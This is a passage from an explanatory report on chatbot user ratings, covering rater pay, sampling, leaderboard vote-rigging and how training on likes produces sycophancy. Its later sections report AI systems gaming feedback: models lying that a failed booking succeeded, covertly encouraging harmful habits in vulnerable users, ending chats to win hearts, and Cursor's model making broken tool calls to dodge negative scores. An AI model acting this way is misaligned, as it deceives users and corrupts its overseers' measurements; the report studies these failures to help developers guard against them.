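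Testers and users also write different prompts. BlenderBot 3's safety filter was trained mainly on crowdworkers' conversations and Wikipedia discussions. Xu and colleagues found that it scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 at recognising unsafe messages from those sources, but only 51 on conversations with organic users. The drop was partly because the filter was already running, so the unsafe messages left in the data were ones it had missed. After training on examples from organic users, the filter scored 98 on their conversations.

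*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared ratings from two groups of paid testers. One group acted out emotional situations with each of four older chatbots, and the other only read the transcripts. The chatters' and readers' ratings of the same conversation had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the chatters', with a correlation of 0.58. The two groups' average scores for each chatbot had a correlation of 0.97, though four chatbots make for a weak test. Outsiders may therefore be able to pick the better chatbot while often misjudging whether a particular conversation went well. The chatters were also acting, so real users in distress might disagree with both groups.

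### Payment by the rating or by the hour

Paying for each rating rewards speed. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study of bias, paid each of 454 workers $1.15 for reading the instructions and $0.50 for each judgement. At that rate, a worker who spends two minutes on each judgement earns $15 an hour, and one who spends 30 seconds earns $60. The researchers favoured short prompts and answers to save the workers' time, so the results are less informative about long ones.

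Paying testers per rating can also push ratings upwards. If a dislike opens a menu of reasons, testers finish sooner by clicking like. The team can remove this incentive by asking for a reason after likes too. It can also mix in a few answers with obvious planted errors and check which testers like them.

It's hard to say how common careless rating is. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) excluded 481 people to get 1,100 usable participants, mostly for failing an attention check. Svikhnushina and Pu rejected 25% of assignments despite recruiting only workers with long and nearly spotless records. But *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) removed fewer than 1.6% of its participants, using a language model that warned people about low-effort messages as they wrote them. The strictness of the checks probably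 explains much of this range. None of the three studies compared ways of paying participants.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison. IBM had two groups write test conversations with a chatbot that answers from documents, and correct its answers. Seven in-house annotators were paid by the hour, while 40 from an outside firm were paid only per accepted conversation.

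| | In-house, hourly pay | Outside, pay per accepted conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per conversation | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Share of answers corrected | 92% | 71% |
| Document searches per answer | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Conversations accepted on review | 87% | 69% |

The outside annotators wrote much shorter conversations, as one would expect if they stopped once they had done enough to get paid. The difference in effort per answer was smaller.

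Pay may not be the main cause, though. The in-house annotators were more experienced and could message the researchers directly, while the outside firm relayed all questions and feedback between its annotators and the researchers. In a pilot, before the researchers had given any feedback, the two groups' conversations were about equally long. The in-house annotators also did the reviewing, so they may have judged their own group's work more leniently. Researchers could test the effect of pay more cleanly by randomly assigning testers to hourly or piece-rate pay and having them all rate the same answers.

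### Quotas, guided tasks and prizes

A daily quota could have much the same effect as a piece rate, especially on testers who are behind at the end of the day. They may write short prompts that get short answers. This is a prediction, but a team can check it by comparing each tester's first and last 20 ratings of the day.

Quotas for particular kinds of people cause a different problem. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted 45% of their American participants to be conservatives. They filled the places for liberals and moderates within days at $2.25 each, then raised the payment to $3.00 to attract more conservatives. The late recruits may have been less interested in the subject than the early ones. Comparing conservatives who joined at each rate would help show whether this affected the results.

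Guided tasks can greatly change the apparent failure rate. After the pilot, Rosenthal and colleagues asked for harder questions that the chatbot would answer badly enough to need editing. The in-house group then corrected 92% of answers, up from 41%, and the outside group corrected 71%, up from 28%. Some of the increase may have come from changes to the annotation software, and the outside firm had already discarded 309 of its 800 conversations. Still, anyone who read the corrections as a measure of quality would think the chatbot had become much worse. A team should label guided prompts, report them separately and always leave testers some time to ask what they like.

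Prizes encourage people to look for whatever the judges reward. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) ran from 30 November to 31 December and offered up to 20 prizes of $500 in credits for the company's developer services. Entries had to be based on problematic outputs, such as harmful or untruthful ones. Three employees scored the entries on what they revealed about risks in ordinary use, on novelty and on ideas for gathering feedback from more people. Participants could enter as often as they liked but win only once.

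These rules favour unusual faults. The hundredth report of an invented reference would score poorly for novelty, even though a hundred reports would suggest the fault was common. Developer credits appeal mainly to people who write software. The contest also excluded residents of Brazil, Italy, Vietnam and several other places, so faults in Portuguese, Italian or Vietnamese may have received less attention. A contest like this can be a good way to discover problems, but the team has to search a random sample of traffic to find out how common each one is.

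### Volunteers and staff

Volunteers often want the project to succeed. An Arabic speaker who tests a chatbot because they want better Arabic AI may forgive a clumsy answer that would make an ordinary user leave. Another volunteer may spend an evening trying to trick it with riddles. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of ChatGPT users, people who often read or listened to material about AI were slightly more confident in their ability to evaluate such systems, but the survey didn't measure whether they were better at it.

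A team can compare volunteers with randomly invited users by having both groups rate the same answers. Hiding the models' names until people have voted, as compar:IA does, makes it harder for fans of a model to favour it.

Employees may be reluctant to criticise a colleague's work, and they may avoid prompts that they know the chatbot handles badly. IBM's in-house and outside annotators were asked how much worse their conversations would be without each of eight features of the company's annotation software. The in-house group gave six of the features higher scores than the outside group did, which is a small hint of loyalty. With only seven people, this is very weak evidence, and the in-house group may simply have used the features more. A team can check for loyalty by having staff and outsiders compare its model with a rival's without knowing which is which.

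### When a few people supply most of the ratings

Suppose testers rate 10,000 answers and dislike 13% of them. If the ratings were all independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

But one person's ratings aren't independent, because strict testers dislike more answers than lenient ones. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance:

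design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person.

If 75 people, about as many as tested Fanar on a typical day, supply the 10,000 ratings, *m* is about 133. If *ρ* is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect is about 7.6. This multiplies the margin of error by the square root of 7.6, to about 1.8 points. The 10,000 ratings then give about as much precision as 1,300 independent ones.

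Even a correlation of 0.05 means that testers' dislike rates typically differ from the average by seven or eight percentage points. One tester might dislike 6% of answers and another 20%. The table gives the margin of error, in percentage points, for different assumed correlations.

| Ratings | People | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.05 | *ρ* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 75 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
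| 100,000 | 75 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same 75 people barely reduces the margin of error unless the correlation is very low, but spreading the original 10,000 ratings over 1,000 people reduces it a lot. The formula also assumes everyone rates equally often. If 15 of the 75 people supply half the ratings, the margin rises from 1.8 to about 2.2 points.

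This matters most when a team wants to draw conclusions about people other than its testers. It matters less when the same testers compare two versions of a model, because a strict tester will probably be strict with both.

A team that records who gave each rating can use its own data to estimate the correlation between ratings from the same person. It can also use a mixed-effects model, which accounts for each person's general tendency to like or dislike answers. *PLURAL* (2026), a study of cultural values in AI, uses such a model to account for differences between questions as well as between people, since several people judged each question.

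### Language, country, age and expertise

The margin of error doesn't cover biases that all the testers share. If all 75 are students in Doha, a precise estimate of their dislike rate could still be far from the rate among Moroccan pensioners.

Some groups are hard to recruit. *PLURAL* couldn't find enough participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe on the recruitment site Prolific. To double-check ratings of answers about culture, *CARE* (2025) recruited four additional Chinese annotators, four Japanese and only one Arab. One extra rater can't represent everyone from Morocco to Oman or show how much Arabs disagree with each other.

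In the countries where *PLURAL* did find enough people, it compared the original model with one trained on its data about values. The estimated chance that a participant would prefer the trained model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was compatible with no preference. These results aren't enough to conclude that Brazilians and Indians have different tastes, because the gap could be partly due to chance.

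Scores on a scale are hard to compare across countries. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about using chatbots for emotional support. British and American respondents gave higher scores than people in mainland Europe on all three measures, including benefits and trust, and the Dutch gave the lowest. The Dutch may be more sceptical, or just less inclined to pick the top of a five-point scale. Either way, a company that replaced British testers with Dutch ones could see its scores fall without any change in the chatbot. Asking testers to choose between two answers mostly avoids this problem.

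Age may affect people's ratings of chatbots more than politics or ethnicity does, at least in Britain and America. Petrova and colleagues had over 23,000 people there compare 28 models. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Magistral, a French model, came first among Americans under 35 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the models had very similar scores, so a small difference in taste could move a model several places. The researchers work for Prolific, which benefits if companies worry about who their raters are.

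Even a representative panel can only rate the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found wide disagreement within each country about which answers were best. The answers that 21 models gave in English leaned towards secular and individualistic values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. If a grieving user wants religious comfort and both models offer only secular advice, the user's vote won't record that preference.

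Expertise matters most for facts, since a panel of students could easily like an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine. Experience is an unreliable guide to what people know, and a short test with known answers would be better. In IBM's survey, three of the ten outside annotators who had written more than 100 conversations still put the steps of the task in the wrong order.

### How an average can hide opposed groups

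Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions on 20 controversial issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants first gave their own position on the issue, then said how strongly they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the level of agreement to a score from 0 to 1. The last column below shows what would happen if 70% of the raters took the liberal side.

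| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Equal average | Average with 70% liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Grok's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT, giving both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When both sides are weighted equally, the first three answers have nearly the same average rating, although two of them please one side and annoy the other. A team that saw only the average might treat the three as interchangeable. With a mostly liberal panel, the liberal argument would seem better than Grok's answer and the conservative one worse, purely because of who rated them.

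Giving both sides worked best overall, but these scores are averages across issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that argued their side. A team should therefore report each group's score, by issue where it has enough ratings.

Country or party labels can also be too crude. Many participants took liberal positions on some issues and conservative ones on others, so Stray and colleagues grouped them by their view on each issue. For an Arabic chatbot, asking whether users want religious guidance may be more useful than asking which country they live in.

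### Hostile and strategic raters

Some people try to mislead a chatbot or its developers. Xu and colleagues describe about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users as adversarial or toxic, but only 26% of its conversations as adversarial. They call the cut-off between standard and adversarial conversations "relatively arbitrary". People who insult a chatbot may still rate it honestly, as many of these users seem to have done.

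Xu and colleagues used the ratings themselves to identify unreliable raters. They trained a model on part of the feedback, used it to predict the rest, and removed the ratings of anyone who disagreed with the predictions too often. A reward model trained on the remaining feedback correctly classified 82.0% of test messages as good or bad, up from 80.7% without the filter. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' judgements reached 88.8%, but crowdworkers had also supplied the correct answers for the test, which gave their judgements an advantage.

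A filter like this can flag an unusual opinion as sabotage. If most users like cheerful answers and a small group finds them insulting, that group's ratings will keep differing from the predictions. The team should check whether the filter removes ratings from some languages or countries more than others, and read some of the conversations before discarding their ratings.

The incentive to cheat is stronger in public rankings, because a high place can bring a company customers and investment. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites research in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) puts the number of rigged votes needed at roughly a thousand. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues,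 2026) found that manipulating under 2% of about 100,000 votes could move many models up two or three places.

These experiments used past votes or simulated sites, so they show that the rankings can be rigged, not that anyone has rigged them. A few votes can change the order partly because neighbouring models often have almost equal scores. For the same reason, a two-place lead is weak evidence that one model is better, even if every vote is honest.

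Arena has added defences including bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address and a search for malicious users, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). These probably work better against bots than against a company's employees, each voting from home. Hiding the models' names helps, but Fleisig and colleagues found that outsiders can often work out which model wrote an answer.

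A team that collects ratings in its own product can take similar precautions. It can limit how much any one account contributes to the total, look for bursts of ratings from new accounts, and check whether a result holds when the most active raters are excluded. The last check also shows whether honest but very active users have too much influence.

### What to disclose about raters

Readers can't judge most of these problems unless the team describes its raters. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* does this well. It reports the payment, the number of workers, the workers' most common nationalities and the recruitment site. The median worker gave 31 ratings and the most active gave 105, out of about 13,000 judgements in all, so readers can tell that no single worker had much influence.

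A team should also disclose what it told raters to do, whom it excluded and why, and how the results differ between groups. It should say whether any raters were employees. All this can fit in a paragraph, as in this hypothetical example:

In March, we paid 75 testers by the hour to rate 10,000 answers, and the ten most active supplied 30% of the ratings. All 75 were native Arabic speakers, 50 lived in Qatar or Egypt, and six were our own employees. We excluded three other people who repeatedly liked answers with planted errors. Testers disliked 13% of the answers, with a margin of error of about 2 points if ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. We chose the topic of 60% of the prompts, and testers disliked 14% of the answers on those topics, compared with 11% on topics they chose themselves.

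## What happens when ratings steer training and launches

Monitoring ratings alone doesn't change a chatbot, but training it to earn likes or launching whichever version earns the most does. After that, a like may no longer mean what it did before.

Suppose users like 60% of accurate answers and 40% of inaccurate ones, and flattery adds 20 percentage points to either figure. A chatbot that is accurate 80% of the time and flatters 5% of the time gets likes on 57% of its answers if everyone rates. Flattery contributes only one point of that, so a fall in likes probably means accuracy has fallen. But perfect accuracy would raise the share of likes only to 61%, while flattery in every answer would raise it to 76%. Training for likes would therefore favour flattery much more than accuracy, and flattery is probably easier to learn.

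### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user scores *g* points more than every correction. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × *e*^(*βg*),

where *β* is how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and *g* is 1. If *β* is 1, it will agree 40% of the time after training, and if *β* is 3, it will agree 83% of the time. The raters' preference is the same in both cases. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief to begin with is much safer, because there is little for the training to amplify.

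Even a reward signal that scores corrections higher than agreement on average can lead to more agreement. Some systems generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Suppose corrections always score 6, while one in ten agreeing answers is charming enough to score 10 and the rest score 3. Such a system will keep an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the answers it generates scores 10.

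| Answers generated | Chance that the chosen answer agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 100 | 87% |

Using the reward signal to choose among four answers seems to discourage sycophancy, but a set of 100 usually includes a charming wrong answer to pick. A signal that looks safe in a small experiment can therefore fail when the team optimises harder. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every setup they tried.

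### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used ratings both to train its sycophantic GPT-4o update and to decide whether to launch it. According to the company's fuller account, published on 2 May, it trains models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

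In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff then spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy quickly, and on Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say whether the thumbs ratings had turned negative by then, so it's unclear whether they helped expose the problem.

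The company is much surer of what it did than of why the model changed.

| Claim in OpenAI's account of 2 May | How firmly OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs ratings | Stated as fact |
| No test required for launch tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
| Each change may have contributed once they were combined | "Early assessment" |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | What the company believes |
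| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI's explanation would account for why each change looked good when tested separately. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If only one new signal is added, the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall, but if both are added, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

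OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that staff found the cause was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. That is plausible, but the best test would be to train the same update without the thumbs signal, and none of the three accounts mentions such a test.

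The investigation also suggests that the warning before launch was more specific than OpenAI acknowledged. The company wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. A larger test would probably have found the same thing, since people may really have preferred the new version over a short period.

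OpenAI then went back to a version from late March, which reduced the sycophancy but did not end it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described that version as too sycophantic as well, but OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones.

### Meta's hearts

Meta's experiment with heart emojis provides much better measurements, because the company compared versions that differed only in how strongly it had trained them to earn hearts. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were common enough to collect in large numbers, clearly positive and correlated with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who like chatbots may be more likely both to give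 hearts and to return.

The team trained a model to predict hearts from a million examples, 10% of which had received one. Given a random answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten versions of the assistant also had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave those versions hearts, but none of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts.

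The team then used the predictor as a reward signal, alongside signals for helpfulness and safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
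| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues write that the trained models maintained helpfulness and safety, but their figures show a drop in helpfulness, which they put at 16% for the aggressive version. That percentage is hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. If the scores are well calibrated, a gap of 0.25 points means that expert annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. This loss is modest but seems too large to accept for 28 hearts.

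Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. As a result, the aggressively trained version started ending conversations for no apparent reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, even though the moderate one had no obvious repetition.

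The predictor was fairly accurate. Its scores rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained versions, both within the margin of error of the actual gains in hearts. The larger problem was that hearts mostly reflected tone. The predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes scored correct refusals too low. Filtering the training data barely reduced this second fault, so the team relied on the safety signal to counteract it.

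### Models trained on simulated users

A model may also learn to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users tended to dislike being told about the error and couldn't see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

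In another setting, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Only 2% were vulnerable, meaning they would reward encouragement of a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

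Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training.

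This is good evidence that such targeting is possible, but not that it is common in real products. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the Llama model is far weaker than today's chatbots. The problem also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Rewarding long or joyful replies

Implicit feedback has similar problems, and the choice of signal matters a great deal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used BlenderBot conversations to train models that predict how a user will react to a message. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate messages and sent the one with the best predicted reaction. Crowdworkers compared the selected messages with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for bad behaviour.

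| Reaction the system aimed for | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Aiming for any reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people answer when provoked. Aiming for joy halved their number. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 messages per version, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

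Joy looks like the best of these signals, but Pang and colleagues didn't measure flattery, which often pleases people. They also point out that avoiding controversy could prevent serious discussion of, say, an injustice the user has suffered.

### How much do people prefer agreement?

More recent work suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than the GPT-4o case might imply. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was slightly larger in a dataset from Anthropic and almost zero in one designed to collect diverse values from five countries.

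Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right and a good chatbot should agree. But for false moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair accusation against a friend, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in the five-country dataset. The results therefore depend on the raters and their instructions, and a low average can hide a strong preference for agreement in the cases where agreeing does harm.

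Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other causes of sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI had no evidence in 2025 that memory broadly increased sycophancy, but this result makes that more likely.

A reward model trained on broader data can also be less biased than raw ratings. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions had more thumbs-up than average. The researchers then used one of Anthropic's standard reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. This did not much change the share of potentially harmful answers, so the reward model did not amplify the problem, but it did not correct it either.

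### Why use ratings at all?

Ratings come from people who wanted something from the chatbot, and they can expose faults that experts didn't think to look for. After the rollback, OpenAI still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". "Usually" may be too strong, since crowdworkers approved of about half the messages that BlenderBot 3's users had disliked. Even so, BlenderBot 3x, which Meta trained on users' ratings, gave about half as many responses that crowdworkers judged nonsensical as BlenderBot 3 did.

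Replacing user ratings with LLM judges can still produce a model that agrees when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with LLM judges, instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy led to about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down.

Dislikes are probably safer to use than likes, because few people dislike an answer for being too flattering. A team can use dislikes to find difficult prompts, as Fanar's team did, and have experts choose the better new answer. A complaint that gives a reason can also help a model correct its answer. But the team has to remove dislikes of correct refusals and unwelcome facts, or the model will learn to avoid those too.

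### Which safeguards are worth having

A team that trains on ratings should keep at least one different kind of measure, such as expert fact-checks, that it never trains on. Setting aside a tenth of the thumbs ratings isn't enough, because a flattering chatbot would do well on those too. The team should also use this measure sparingly. If it tries 50 versions and launches the one with the highest score, it is optimising for that score even though it never trained on it.

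One way to test for sycophancy is to ask a chatbot a question neutrally, ask it again with the user stating a false belief, and count how often the answer changes. The test also needs cases where the user states a true belief, because otherwise a chatbot that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled the claims in their 3,298 test messages for this reason. Standard tests missed most of the harm in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, so the team should also test conversations like the ones it trains on, including some with vulnerable users.

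Ratings collected days or weeks after a conversation can catch advice that turned out badly. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't explain how it would measure it. Delayed ratings would probably detect the regret that some Claude users expressed after sending messages it had drafted. They would be less useful for detecting false beliefs that users still held. Counting how many users return is an unreliable substitute, because the sycophantic GPT-4o looked like an improvement by that measure.

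Limiting the weight of ratings is easy and useful, but no single weight is safe for every model. Even Meta's moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, so that a needless goodbye would get no reward. Shapira and colleagues instead calculate the smallest penalty for agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising during training. To apply this penalty, a team would have to know when the user is wrong, and the penalty wouldn't remove sycophancy the model already had.

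The safeguard most likely to have stopped the GPT-4o update is the authority to block a launch on qualitative evidence, since testers already had doubts about the update. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let users who opt in try some updates early.

Testers will sometimes be wrong, and some people dislike any change of tone. A sensible rule would be to pause the launch for a few days when testers raise a serious doubt, so that someone can collect examples and test for the suspected fault. The final decision shouldn't rest only with people whose targets depend on usage.

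### What developers have reported since

OpenAI continued to use signals from users after the rollback. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses which model answers each request. The company continuously trains the router on when users switch models, how often they prefer responses, and measured correctness. The router can't make a model more flattering, but it could learn to send people to whichever model flatters them more.

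GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI made it warmer in August 2025, with more phrases like "good question". OpenAI said its internal tests found no increase in flattery, but that result depends on what the tests counted. A test that checks only for agreement with false claims would miss empty praise.

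For conversations with people in distress, OpenAI relied on experts instead. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with an October 2025 update that reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

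In 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its model continuously on how users reacted to it. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Coding suits this kind of training because users soon find out whether a program runs.

Cursor's model still learned to cheat. According to a summary on daily.dev, it made broken requests to its software tools to avoid negative scores and asked unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. The company released a new version every five hours. At that pace, it would release nine or ten versions in the two days OpenAI spent watching GPT-4o, so people couldn't review each one that carefully, and automatic tests would have to catch most of the faults.
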